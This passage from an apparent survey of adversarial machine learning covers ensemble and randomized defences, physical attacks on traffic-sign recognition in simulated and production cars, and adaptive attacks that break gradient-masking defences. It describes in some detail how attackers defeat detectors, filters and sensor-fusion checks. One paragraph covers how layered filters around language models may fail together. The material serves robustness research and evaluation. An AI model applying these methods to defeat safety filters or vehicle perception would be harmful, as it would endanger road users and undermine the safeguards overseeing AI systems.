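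They then searched for settings that did well against both attacks. The best ensemble with separate training data reached 62% against transfer attacks and 44% against query attacks. Adversarially trained ensembles reached about 69% and 68%. Their ordinary accuracy was nearly the same, but training them took far more computation.

### Ensembles of weak defences

Defenders can also combine different defences, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested three such combinations against an attacker with full knowledge of the defences. They found adversarial examples for every picture they tried, and measured how much larger the perturbation had to be in L2 distance.

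The first combination, feature squeezing, classifies a picture three times: unchanged, with fewer colours, and after smoothing. It rejects the picture if the answers differ too much. Reducing colours should remove small changes to many pixels, while smoothing should remove large changes to a few. On handwritten digits, beating the combination took an average perturbation of length 4.76, compared with 3.86 for colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the combination seemed easier to beat than colour reduction alone, at 0.60 compared with 0.95. But an example that passes the combined check will usually fool the colour-reduced version too, so the 0.95 probably came from a weaker search for adversarial examples.

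The second combination used a general digit classifier alongside specialists that each distinguished only some of the digits. He and colleagues minimised the sum of the losses of all the relevant classifiers, which produced examples that they all confidently misclassified. The perturbations were 81% longer than for a single classifier.

For the third defence, they combined three detectors of adversarial examples that other researchers had designed separately, and rejected a picture if any detector flagged it. The attacker only had to lower the highest of the three detector scores while keeping the picture misclassified. This took a perturbation of length 0.18, compared with 0.11 for a network without detectors, and the change was still invisible.

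Transfer between the detectors helps explain the result. Examples built to pass the detector by Metzen and colleagues also passed the other two 51% and 92% of the time. Examples built to pass the detector by Feinman and colleagues passed the other two only 21% and 18% of the time, so the three did not share all their weaknesses. The combinations forced the attacker to add 60% or 80% more distortion, which could matter under a very tight limit on distortion. But He and colleagues reasonably judged this increase too small to call the result a strong defence.

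*ATHENA* (2020) argues that two or three transformations are too few to be effective against every kind of attack, but that many diverse weak defences can complement one another. It trains a separate classifier for each transformation of the input and combines their predictions, for example by majority vote. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) used adaptive attacks to test ensembles built on transformations and concluded that the ensembles do not provide the expected robustness. For security applications, *CARE* (2024) reviews findings on both sides and considers it still unclear whether ensembles make a system more robust.

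### The dispute over "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere", which forms an ensemble inside a single network. The system makes noisy copies of a picture at several resolutions and feeds them to the network together. Small classifiers attached to different layers each score every category, and a rule called CrossMax combines the scores.

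CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that a very confident layer has no advantage. It then subtracts each category's highest score across the layers from all of that category's scores. Finally, it takes the third-highest resulting score for each category and chooses the category where that score is largest. One or two misled layers therefore cannot decide the outcome by themselves.

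*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that the defence's inventors claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories, without adversarial training. The defence also looked promising because attacks with an unlimited budget produced recognisable features of the chosen category, such as a cat's, as they often do against robust models.

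Zhang and colleagues trained the defence with its inventors' public code. Under AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255, it kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100. They then built a stronger attack in stages, testing each stage on 100 images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Gradient attack with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
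| The same, built on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Averaging over the randomness as well | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax with a plain average made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. The attacker built adversarial examples on this simpler version, which had useful gradients, and transferred them to the real system. CrossMax had mostly hidden the direction of attack. Combining this attack with a second one lowered accuracy slightly further, to 10.9% and 13.6%.

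The first version of Zhang and colleagues' report contained a bug that produced perturbations ten times larger than the budget allowed. Fort discovered the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version. After the correction, most of the public model's claimed robustness still disappeared under existing techniques. The inventors also reported higher robustness for larger models and for models with adversarial training, but did not release them, so Zhang and colleagues could not test them.

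### Picking one model at random

Picking a member at random can help even when every member is easy to fool. Suppose the marketplace has two filters, and a seller can make a photograph of a gun brighter or darker by an amount t between −1 and 1. Filter A gives the photograph a gun score of 0.8 − t, and filter B gives it 0.8 + t. Each filter reports a gun if its score is above zero.

Brightening the picture by 1 lowers A's score to −0.2 but raises B's to 1.8. Darkening it does the reverse. The seller can beat either filter alone every time, but no single change beats both. If the marketplace picks a filter at random for each upload, the seller succeeds half the time. Uploading the same picture repeatedly improves the seller's odds, as it does against other random defences.

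In this case a vote is better, because the average of the two scores is always 0.8, so the seller never succeeds. But if A's score were 0.8 − 3t, brightening the picture by 1 would lower it to −2.2 and the average to −0.2, and the seller would succeed against the vote every time. Random picking would still limit the seller to one success in two attempts, on average.

The same reasoning shows when a random mixture beats its better member. Let a be the share of pictures on which an attacker can fool A, and b the share for B. Let o be the share on which the attacker can fool either one, and c the share on which a single perturbation fools both. If the system picks each model half the time, the attack success rate is

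(a + b)/2 − (o − c)/2

The mixture outperforms the better of the two models only if o − c is larger than the difference between a and b. With a = b = 50%, o = 40% and c = 10%, the attacker succeeds 35% of the time. With a = 40%, b = 60%, o = 35% and c = 25%, the attacker succeeds 45% of the time, and the defender would do better to use A alone.

Two theoretical results on the value of randomness reach different conclusions, but they are compatible because they assume different attackers. *Randomization matters* (Pinot et al., 2020) penalises the attacker for changing an input. It proves that, under mild conditions on the data, some randomised classifier outperforms any given deterministic one. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia et al., 2023) allows any change within a set limit without penalty. It proves that, for two categories, some deterministic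 classifier does at least as well as any given randomised one.

A short argument shows why the later result holds. Let p(x) be the probability that a random filter reports a gun in picture x, and let m be the lowest value to which an attacker can reduce it. The random filter then misses the gun with probability 1 − m. A fixed filter can instead report a gun whenever p(x) is above a set threshold between 0 and 1. The attacker beats every fixed filter with a threshold of m or more, which is a share 1 − m of them. The same reasoning applies to harmless pictures. Averaged over all thresholds, the fixed filters make as many errors as the random one, so at least one of them must do as well or better.

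Instead of picking one of two filters at random, a system can run both and report a gun if either filter does, or only if both do. In the brightness example, the either-filter rule catches every gun, while random picking catches half. The either-filter rule also raises more false alarms on harmless photographs, which may matter less to a marketplace whose attackers all want to hide weapons. Random picking has the practical advantage of running only one model per upload. The proof covers only two categories.

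An attack that follows the average gradient can miss weaknesses in a random mixture. In the first brightness example, brightening the picture raises A's error and lowers B's by the same amount, so their average gradient is zero. The attack stays where it started, although moving either way would fool one filter. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) showed in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that testing with standard attacks based on averaging can badly overestimate the robustness of such mixtures. Their attack, ARC, works through the members one at a time and keeps a change if it increases the chance of fooling a randomly chosen member. Against ARC, the randomised ensembles they tested were more vulnerable than ordinary adversarially trained models.

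### A guarantee based on hidden categories

Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019), in *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, proposed a voting ensemble and proved, under a stated assumption, that it protects against transfer attacks. The defender secretly sorts the categories into two groups at random, such as dogs, ships and frogs in one group and everything else in the other, and trains a model to tell the groups apart. The defender repeats this with a new random split for each of M models, which gives each category its own codeword, a list of M group labels.

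To classify a picture, the system collects the answers of the M models and finds the closest codeword. If more than a fraction r of the answers differ from that codeword, the system returns no label, which counts as a failure for the attacker. Two codewords differ in about half their positions, so an attacker who wants a dog to pass as a cat has to change the answers of many models without knowing which classes any of them separates.

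The proof assumes that every permitted perturbation fails to change the answer of a newly drawn model with at least some probability δ, when that model puts the true and the desired category in different groups. The chance of moving the ensemble to a particular wrong category is then at most

exp(−2M · (δ/2 − r)²)

provided that r is below δ/2. With δ = 0.4 and r = 0.05, this is about 11% for 50 models and 0.01% for 200. With 200 models and r = 0.15, it rises to 37%. The defender can set r low only if the individual models rarely err on ordinary pictures. Shi and colleagues therefore consider their method incompatible with standard robust training, which makes models less accurate.

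The guarantee covers an attacker who chooses all queries before seeing any answers. It does not cover attackers who adapt their queries to earlier answers or who obtain the models. The random splits act as a secret key, and the proof reduces the security of the whole ensemble to a simpler question about one random model, but does not show that the answer is favourable.

Shi and colleagues tested the assumption on CIFAR-10 with 40 random models and attacks built on a standard network. It held for most pairs of categories, but many pictures were vulnerable when the attacker aimed for "frog". They suggest that frogs are so distinctive that a network learns to detect them whichever group they are in, so the attacker can add frog-like features without knowing the split. Other datasets may contain such categories, and a defender would have to check each one against stronger attacks than those available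 in 2019.

### Voting with a certificate

In *CEAR*, Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026) combined an ensemble with randomized smoothing, a method for proving robustness. They trained five networks on noisy pictures, with a different amount of noise for each, combined the networks' predictions, and applied the smoothing to the whole ensemble. This yields certified accuracy, the share of pictures that the system classifies correctly with a guarantee, at a chosen confidence level, that no perturbation up to a given length will change the answer.

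On CIFAR-10, with moderate noise and perturbations up to a length of 0.5, certified accuracy was 37% for a single smoothed network, 46% for an earlier ensemble called SWEEN, and 51% for the best version of CEAR, which gave every network the same amount of noise. Varying the noise to make the networks more different lowered CEAR's certified accuracy to 45%. With heavier noise and perturbations up to a length of 1, however, a version with varied noise did best, at 20% compared with 11% for the single network. CEAR took about five times as long to run as one network.

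Sadig and colleagues report a larger gain against actual attacks with a budget of 0.03 per colour value, which succeeded 97% of the time against the single network and 46% against CEAR. However, they built each attack on one member at a time and then tested it on the ensemble, while the attack on the single network was fully white-box. An attacker with all five networks would target their combined prediction and average over the noise, and would probably succeed more than 46% of the time. The certificate also covers that attacker, but only for perturbations within its proven length.

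## Systems made of many components

An ensemble gives several models the same task. Most deployed systems also divide the work among components with different tasks. In a self-driving car, a detector finds objects in each camera frame, a tracker follows them between frames, a planner chooses a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering and braking. To make the car run a stop sign, an attacker has to cause an error in the detector that persists through all the other components.

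If a system's other components usually correct a model's mistake, the system could be hard to attack even though every model in it is easy to fool. Gmail's scanning pipeline is one counterexample, because it delivered an altered malicious PDF. Most of the measurements come from driving, where researchers can compare an attack's component-level success, such as the share of camera frames in which the detector misses a stop sign, with its system-level success, the share of drives in which the car fails to stop.

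### Hidden stop signs in a simulated car

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, made this comparison for three published attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, which use printed patterns to make detectors overlook a stop sign. The researchers printed full-size signs, filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away, and measured how often four detectors found the sign in each stretch of road. They then drove a simulated car towards a stop sign at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour, randomly discarding its detections to match the measured rates. The rest of the simulated car consisted of a standard tracker, a planner from the real driving system Baidu Apollo, and a type of speed controller used in another real system, OpenPilot.

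The most successful attack hid the sign 71% of the time, and the average was about 45%. The car stopped at the sign in all ten runs at each speed because the tracker keeps a sign on its list until the detector has missed it in several consecutive frames. At 30 miles per hour, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Between 20 and 15 metres from the SIB sign, one of the detectors still found it in 90% of frames, so the sign was on the tracker's list when the car had to start braking.

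A simple calculation shows how much a tracker can absorb. Suppose the detector misses the sign with probability p in each frame, independently, and the tracker drops a sign after R misses in a row. The chance that a given run of R frames contains only misses is

pᴿ

With p = 0.7, the chance of R misses in a row is 12% for R = 6, a setting from Baidu Apollo, and less than one in a million for R = 40, a setting from a research tracker. With p = 0.98, it is 89% and 45%. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu et al., 2019) had already found that attacks aimed only at the detector needed a success rate above 98% to affect tracking. Real misses probably come in longer runs than independent misses would, since a bad viewing angle lasts for many frames. The simulation discarded detections at random, so it may have made the tracker look better than it is.

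The 71% figure also overstates the gap between component and system. It comes from using RP2 against YOLO v2, an older detector that never found even an ordinary stop sign from more than 20 metres away, but it is an average over every distance up to 45 metres. A sign with no adversarial pattern would score 66% by the same calculation. The attack had barely made the detector worse, so the other components had little to correct in this case.

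### An attack designed for the whole car

Wang, Luo and colleagues concluded that the three attacks concentrated on the wrong distances. Hiding a sign has no effect while the sign is beyond the detector's range, and it is too late once the car has reached its braking distance. An attack has to work between these two limits, which depend on the car's speed, brakes and tracker.

The earlier attackers had also prepared their patterns equally for all sign sizes. In a simple camera model, a sign of width L at distance D appears s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. If the car moves at constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign is roughly s pixels wide is therefore proportional to 1/s². The sign is about 50 pixels wide in four times as many frames as it is about 100 pixels wide.

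The researchers redesigned two of the attacks around these facts, again with full knowledge of the detector, and repeated the simulation.

| Attack and detector | Speed (mph) | Runs with a violation, original attack | Runs with a violation, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLO v2 | 25 | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 25 | 0% | 40% |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | 30 | 0% | 100% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 25 | 0% | 10% |
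| FTE, YOLO v5 | 30 | 0% | 80% |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | 35 | 0% | 100% |

The average violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points. Each figure comes from only ten runs, and the 10% required a further adjustment to the attack. Even so, the same tracker, planner and controller that stopped attacks designed without them in mind failed against most attacks that took them into account. Jia and colleagues found something similar for tracking alone. Their attack on the tracker succeeded nearly every time after altering three frames on average, while attacks aimed only at detection succeeded at most 25% of the time.

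The original attacks did sometimes cause violations. The original FTE attack caused them in half of the runs at 35 miles per hour when the tracker dropped a sign after five missed frames and the car braked gently. The attack caused none when the car braked harder, because the car could then start braking later. Wang, Luo and colleagues also tested an earlier attack that uses a printed T-shirt to hide a pedestrian. It caused collisions in about 47% of runs before it was redesigned and 82% afterwards. The zero result for stop signs therefore depended on the particular attacks, settings and objects tested.

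### Tests on production cars

Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tested their attack on a production car rather than in simulation. They drove the car around a test track past speed-limit signs altered to make it read a different limit. They knew nothing about the car's recognition system and designed the signs using their own surrogate models. About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap.

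The 40% figure applies to carefully selected signs. The researchers began with about 1,500 designs, displayed them on a television screen in front of a camera, and kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier from more than 90% of viewing positions. They then chose the most promising ones by hand. A real attacker could do the same, so the figure is a fair guide to what a patient attacker can achieve, but a typical design would do much worse. The researchers also counted an attack as a failure when the car ignored the sign, although that would suit an attacker who wanted to hide the speed limit. Some signs had the unintended effect of freezing the recognition system for about a minute.

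Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested more cars and found that attacks succeeded much less often. They used four 2023 or 2024 car models from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed-limit signs and one recognised both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. The researchers rebuilt the RP2, SIB and FTE attacks, each with two surrogates, and tried to hide the sign in each pair from the car. They drove past each of the 30 resulting combinations three times.

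The attack had no effect in 28 combinations and worked on all three drives in the other two. The success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. Those earlier rates did not predict which attacks would work on a real car. RP2 and SIB, with reported transfer rates of 18.9% and 46.1%, each succeeded in one combination. FTE failed in every test here, although it had a reported rate of 89.8% and its inventors had fooled an unnamed commercial car with it.

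Both successes were against the same car's recognition of stop signs. The low average understates the risk to that car's owner, because an attacker could rent the same model and find out in advance which pattern works. Three drives per combination are also too few to reliably detect an attack that works one time in ten. But even with good methods and several surrogates, the attackers in these tests failed to hide a sign most of the time.

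### How cars remember signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues suspected that part of the explanation was how cars store what they have detected. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove the car past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars always behaved as if the sign were still there. An ordinary tracker deletes an object from memory within about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position.

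This makes sense for a driver, because a speed limit begins at the sign and a lorry may block the view just before it. It also changes what an attacker has to do. Suppose the car has m separate moments at which it could detect a sign and store it, and an attack succeeds at each moment with probability p, independently of the others. To hide a real sign, the attack must succeed at every moment, which has probability

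pᵐ

To make a false sign appear, it must succeed at least once, which has probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

| Success at each moment | Hiding a sign over 20 moments | Making a false sign appear over 20 moments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | almost 0% | 88% |
| 50% | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 12% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 82% | almost 100% |

An average over all frames does not show this difference. An attack that always works during one half of the approach and never during the other has an average success rate of 50%, but it never hides a real sign and always creates a false one.

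Wang, Xie and colleagues recalculated the results of earlier attacks on this basis, for typical driving speeds and detectors the attacker knew fully. RP2's success rate at hiding a stop sign fell from 57% to 7%, FTE's from 48% to 5%, and SIB's from 87% to 45%. A version of SIB that creates false stop signs was only about a third as successful as the hiding version when measured frame by frame, but its success rate reached 88% when memory was included.

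These calculations assume that the moments are independent, but in practice they are not. A pattern that fools the detector in one frame will often fool it in the next, because the view has hardly changed. If success at one moment guaranteed success at all the others, an attack with a 90% success rate would hide the sign on 90% of drives, and an attack with a 10% success rate would create a false sign on 10% of drives. Real results should fall between these figures and those in the table.

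The researchers drove the real cars at 5 miles per hour for safety, which also made the attacks less likely to succeed. The number of moments is d/(vt), where d is the distance over which the car can see the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a detection. If there are 20 moments at 35 miles per hour, there are 140 at 5, and the chance that an attack that works 90% of the time at each moment hides the sign throughout falls from 12% to less than one in a million. The same patterns might therefore succeed more than 6.67% of the time at normal road speeds.

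Memory cannot explain all of the cars' resistance, because the one car without it withstood every attack. The only car that the attacks fooled had memory. Wang, Xie and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor. The cars' detectors may simply have differed too much from the surrogates, but the researchers could not inspect them to check.

### False signs

The calculations suggest that creating a sign should be easier than hiding one. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tested patterns that cars mistake for signs but most people do not. On two production cars, a false 5 km/h limit or "Children Crossing" sign appeared on the display in 97% of drives. This is higher than the 6.67% for hidden signs, as expected, though the comparison is loose because the cars and attack methods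 differed. In outdoor tests at night, a detector mistook a pattern for a stop sign only 48% of the time, but that would be enough if a car needed to detect the sign only once.

A false sign on the display does not necessarily make a car brake. Ma and colleagues also ran their attack in a simulated driving system, where it caused a needless stop in all ten runs, while two earlier attacks caused none. The detector recognised the false sign from one of these, SIB, only from about 15 metres, which left the car too little time to react. An attacker must therefore get the detector to recognise the sign early enough for the car to act on it, so here too the rest of the system makes the task harder than fooling the detector in a single frame.

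A carmaker could require several detections before the car stores a sign, which would block more false signs but make real signs easier to hide. Suppose one attack hides a real sign from the detector 90% of the time, and another uses a false sign that the detector reports 10% of the time. In both cases the detector reports a sign at about one moment in ten, so the car receives the same evidence. If the car needs only one detection in 20 moments, the false sign succeeds 88% of the time and the hiding attack 12%. If it needs five, the false sign succeeds 4% of the time and the hiding attack 96%. No threshold stops both attacks. To tell the two cases apart, the car needs other information, such as a map of real signs.

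### Checks that use other evidence

Wong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, show how much such information can help. They attacked three complete driving programs (TCP, NEAT and Rails) in the CARLA driving simulator. The attacker knew the parameters of the model that processes camera images and could place a printed patch in the scene, but could not alter any other input.

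Patches designed to stop the car worked against all three programs. Patches designed to steer it off course fooled the models in TCP and NEAT, but the cars stayed in their lanes. Both programs compare the direction of the model's planned path with the direction of the next point on a GPS route. If the two differ too much, the program steers towards the GPS point instead. When the researchers switched this rule off in TCP, the patch pushed the car out of its lane. They calculated that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

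The rule works because the patch changes the camera image but not the GPS position. It does not help against the stopping attack, since a route shows where the road goes but not whether something is blocking it. It would also fail against an attacker who could fake the GPS signal, a possibility that Wong and colleagues ruled out. Earlier work that they cite also found that such rules can cause mistakes in ordinary driving.

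NEAT resisted the steering patch even with the rule switched off, probably because its controller, which converts the planned path into steering commands, did not pass on the change. Nobody had designed the controller as a defence. But when the researchers replaced the model's output with a constant turn, a stronger and more persistent error, the controller passed it on and the car left its lane.

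This is accidental complexity, which protects a system because a component built for another purpose happens to absorb the errors that current attacks produce. The tracker that protected the simulated car from the first stop-sign attacks is another example. It uses only the detector's output, so a better pattern on the same sign can defeat both. An engineer who shortens the tracker's memory to make the car more responsive may also remove the protection without noticing. By contrast, a check that supplies independent evidence forces the attacker to change something else as well, and the designers can state what that is.

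Suppose an attack fools a car's camera 80% of the time. If a second check fails 10% of the time whether or not the camera is fooled, the attack gets past both 8% of the time (0.8 × 0.1). If whatever fools the camera also makes the second check fail 90% of the time, the attack gets past both 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). The designer therefore needs to know how often the second check fails when the first has failed, which can't be inferred from the second check's failure rate on ordinary inputs.

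Adding a second sensor does not ensure that the two fail independently. Many self-driving cars combine a camera with LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) found that this combination filtered out simple attacks that fed false points to the LiDAR, because the points did not match the camera image. An attack that kept the points consistent with the image still succeeded. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes a 3D-printed object that both sensors missed, with a success rate of over 90%. The attacker did not need a separate attack for each sensor because the same object was in view of both. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) similarly reports that one object degraded both a camera-only detector and one that also used LiDAR.

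A second sensor can also fail to protect a system because of how the system combines its evidence. In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) altered only the camera image and still made a combined camera and LiDAR model miss real objects and report false ones. The LiDAR data were correct, but the way the model merged the two sources let the false camera data override them. TCP, by contrast, has a fixed rule for when the GPS route overrides the camera.

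*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) reports hardware tests on small research vehicles that drive at walking pace and steer with one camera and one neural network. With no second source of evidence to check the network, its errors went more or less directly to the wheels. On an undisturbed run, steering differed from its usual value by an average of 0.02, on a scale set by the network's output. Lane lines projected onto the floor raised this to 0.27, and a many-step gradient attack raised it to 0.42.

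These figures are weak evidence about road cars. The researchers inserted the gradient attacks in software, as if the attacker had already broken into the vehicle, and allowed each colour value to change by more than a fifth of its range. They measured steering and did not record crashes or lane departures. An attacker with that much access would not need an adversarial example. When the researchers overwrote the network's output directly, the average deviation was 0.72, although it varied widely between trials. This fits Schneier's expectation that attackers will mostly target the ordinary software around a model.

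### Filters around language models

Companies that offer language models often add filters, such as one that screens requests and another that screens replies. A harmful answer then reaches the user only if the model complies and both filters fail. If each of the three fails independently one time in ten, the whole system fails one time in a thousand. But filters built from similar language models may well fail on the same inputs. Gupta and colleagues found that text attacks on vision-language models tended to transfer better between models with the same language component. A check on something other than the text, such as the customer's past behaviour, is less likely to share that weakness. The one-in-a-thousand figure therefore needs testing against attackers who know about the filters and try to defeat the whole system.

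## Attackers who adapt to the defence

A filter, a secret key or a random transformation can stop every attack its designers try and still fail against a new attack designed to get around it. This is the main argument that complex defences are fragile. Such defences often do well against their designers' own attacks, and the designers report the result as the system's robust accuracy, but the best available attack may reduce it to zero.

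Researchers have tested this argument by attacking published defences in batches and adapting the attack to each one. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that in 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten of the methods they examined for detecting adversarial examples. Two similar studies followed in 2018 and 2020.

### How a defence can hide its gradient

Most white-box attacks follow the input gradient, so a defence that denies the attacker a usable gradient will seem to work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking caused by a defence's design, and describes three types.

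Shattered gradients occur when a processing step has no useful slope. Suppose the marketplace rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying a picture. Pixels at 0.53 and 0.54 both become 0.5, so a change that small doesn't affect the output. The gradient is zero, and the attack has no direction to follow. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the same effect in heavily compressed networks, which round their numbers to save memory and so appear to resist simple gradient attacks.

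Stochastic gradients come from randomness in the defence, as in random resizing, and attackers overcome them by averaging.

Vanishing and exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, such as when a defence cleans a picture in many rounds before classifying it. The gradient through the whole chain is the product of the slopes at each step. Over 100 steps, a slope of 0.9 at each step shrinks the gradient to about 0.00003 of its original size, while a slope of 1.1 increases it nearly 14,000-fold.

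To get past a shattered gradient, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replace the troublesome step with a smooth stand-in, but only when computing the gradient. Write the defended system as f(g(x)), where g is the rounding and f is the classifier. Rounding changes a picture only slightly, so g(x) is close to x, and the function x has a slope of 1. The attacker runs the real system forwards, including the rounding, and then uses the approximation

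∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, computed at the point g(x)

Suppose this gradient indicates that a brighter pixel would lower the gun score. The attacker raises the pixel from 0.53 in steps of 0.01. Its rounded value stays at 0.5 until the pixel reaches 0.56, which rounds to 0.6, so a change of 0.03 changes the classifier's input by 0.1. If pixel values are spread evenly, about 30% of pixels can cross a rounding threshold within a budget of 0.03. Each of those pixels changes by 0.1 after rounding, so the average change is still 0.03, and rounding does not weaken the attack even though it hides the direction of attack.

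Using the stand-in for both the forward and backward passes worked much less well or not at all, probably because the attack then targeted a different system from the real one. Attackers used the same trick against the Barrage of Random Transforms by treating each transformation as if it left the image unchanged. For long cleaning processes, an attacker can also search only among images that the process would not alter, and so leave the process out of the calculation.

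### Nine defences from 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Their inventors claimed white-box robustness for all nine but had no mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, without exceeding the perturbation budgets in the original papers. For example, accuracy for a set of defences that compressed, cropped or rebuilt each picture fell from over 60% in the inventors' tests to zero under the new attack. The claims for the other two defences, both forms of adversarial training, held up.

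Defense-GAN, the one that broke only partly, redraws each handwritten digit with an image generator before classifying it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that the generator could produce adversarial examples, which a perfect version of the defence would pass on unchanged. The real version did not reproduce them exactly, so this attack failed. A second attack succeeded 45% of the time. Some of the remaining protection therefore came from the defence's unintended failure to copy images exactly.

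The paper also lists signs that a test has run into hidden gradients:

- a one-step attack does better than a many-step attack;
- an attacker without the model does better than one who has it;
- random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack misses;
- a much larger budget does not help the attacker;
- the attack sometimes fails even with no limit on the perturbation.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A model that combined it with adversarial training scored 80% under its inventors' white-box attack but only 67% under a transfer attack. A white-box attacker can do everything a transfer attacker can, so the lower transfer score showed that the white-box attack was weak. The new attack reduced the model's score to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training kept without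 the encoding. The inventors had trained the model against their own weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

### Thirteen more defences

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report that the share of defences tested against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They re-examined 13 recent defences from leading conferences, including the ADP method for training diverse ensembles, and reduced the accuracy of every one to substantially below what had been claimed. The inventors had often tested their defence with an adaptive attack from an earlier paper, without changing the attack to suit the new defence.

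One of the 13 was k-Winners-Take-All, which hides its gradient on purpose. A tiny change to a picture switches on a different set of signals, so the loss forms many small plateaus, and the gradient describes only the plateau the picture is on. The inventors reported 13% accuracy for the defence alone and 50% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues used 20,000 random perturbations to estimate the average slope over a wider area, and reduced these figures to 0% and 0.16%. Here too, the extra component had cancelled the benefit of adversarial training.

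A defence called "The Odds are Odd" tries to detect adversarial examples by adding noise, on the assumption that noise changes their scores more than those of ordinary pictures. If z_y is the score of the predicted label and z_i the score of another label, the detector computes

D = average of (z_i − z_y) with noise − (z_i − z_y) without noise

and rejects the picture if D is too large for any i. Suppose an ordinary picture of a dog scores 10 for "dog" and 4 for "cat", a difference of −6, and noise changes this to −5.8. D is then only 0.2. An attack that pushes as hard as it can might produce a difference of −25 that noise shrinks to −12, which gives a D of 13. An attack that makes the smallest possible change has the opposite problem. It leaves the picture so close to the boundary that noise easily changes the label.

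Tramèr and colleagues chose an ordinary picture from another category and perturbed the picture they were attacking until the model gave the two nearly the same scores. The detector's inventors had claimed that it caught 71% of adversarial examples, but it caught only 17% of these. A more elaborate version used ten kinds of noise and required thousands of extra computations per picture. It caught only 10%, because each of its tests had to be more lenient to keep false alarms down. When the attack also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none.

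Complexity can make a defence harder to test without making it more robust. One of the 13 defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied combined three networks, four separate scores, random sampling and a detector. Standard attacks did not reduce its digit classifier's accuracy to zero even with a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture plain grey. This was a sign that the attacks were failing rather than that the model was robust. Tramèr and colleagues then tried random perturbations, and accuracy fell below 50% after a few thousand attempts per picture. This worked because the classifier was itself random and mislabelled even unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time. Another defence applied log(exp(y)) to its scores, which has no mathematical effect, but rounding errors made the gradient unstable. The defence failed once the attacker removed this step.

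They conclude that attacks can be simple even when the defence is complex, because often only one or two of the defence's components matter. They add that some versions of these ideas may still improve robustness.

In both studies, the attacker had a full copy of the model. The results refute the white-box claims but do not show that the same defences fail against an attacker who has only a surrogate model. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues considered transfer attacks weak, writing that even the best typically succeed less than half the time. Newer attacks such as OPS do far better against undefended models.

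### What the defender cannot measure

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, give a precise account of what goes wrong in such tests. A model's true adversarial risk, L, is its average error when every input receives the worst permitted perturbation. Nobody can usually compute L for a large network, so testers choose an attack, f, and measure the average error under it, L̂(f). The difference is the model's obscurity to that attack:

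obscurity = L − L̂(f)

Obscurity cannot be negative, because no attack within the budget can do more damage than the worst permitted perturbation. A low measured error may therefore mean that the model is robust, or that it has many adversarial examples this attack does not find.

L is unknown, so obscurity is too, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on both. Uesato and colleagues repeated the original kind of test on several defences, then attacked them with stronger methods.

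| Defence | Accuracy, original kind of test | Accuracy, stronger attack | Obscurity, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelDefend (an image generator cleans each picture) | 75% | under 10% | 65 points |
| Trained denoiser | 75% | 0% | 75 points |
| Random resizing | 36% | under 1% | 35 points |
| JPEG compression | 15% | 0% | 15 points |
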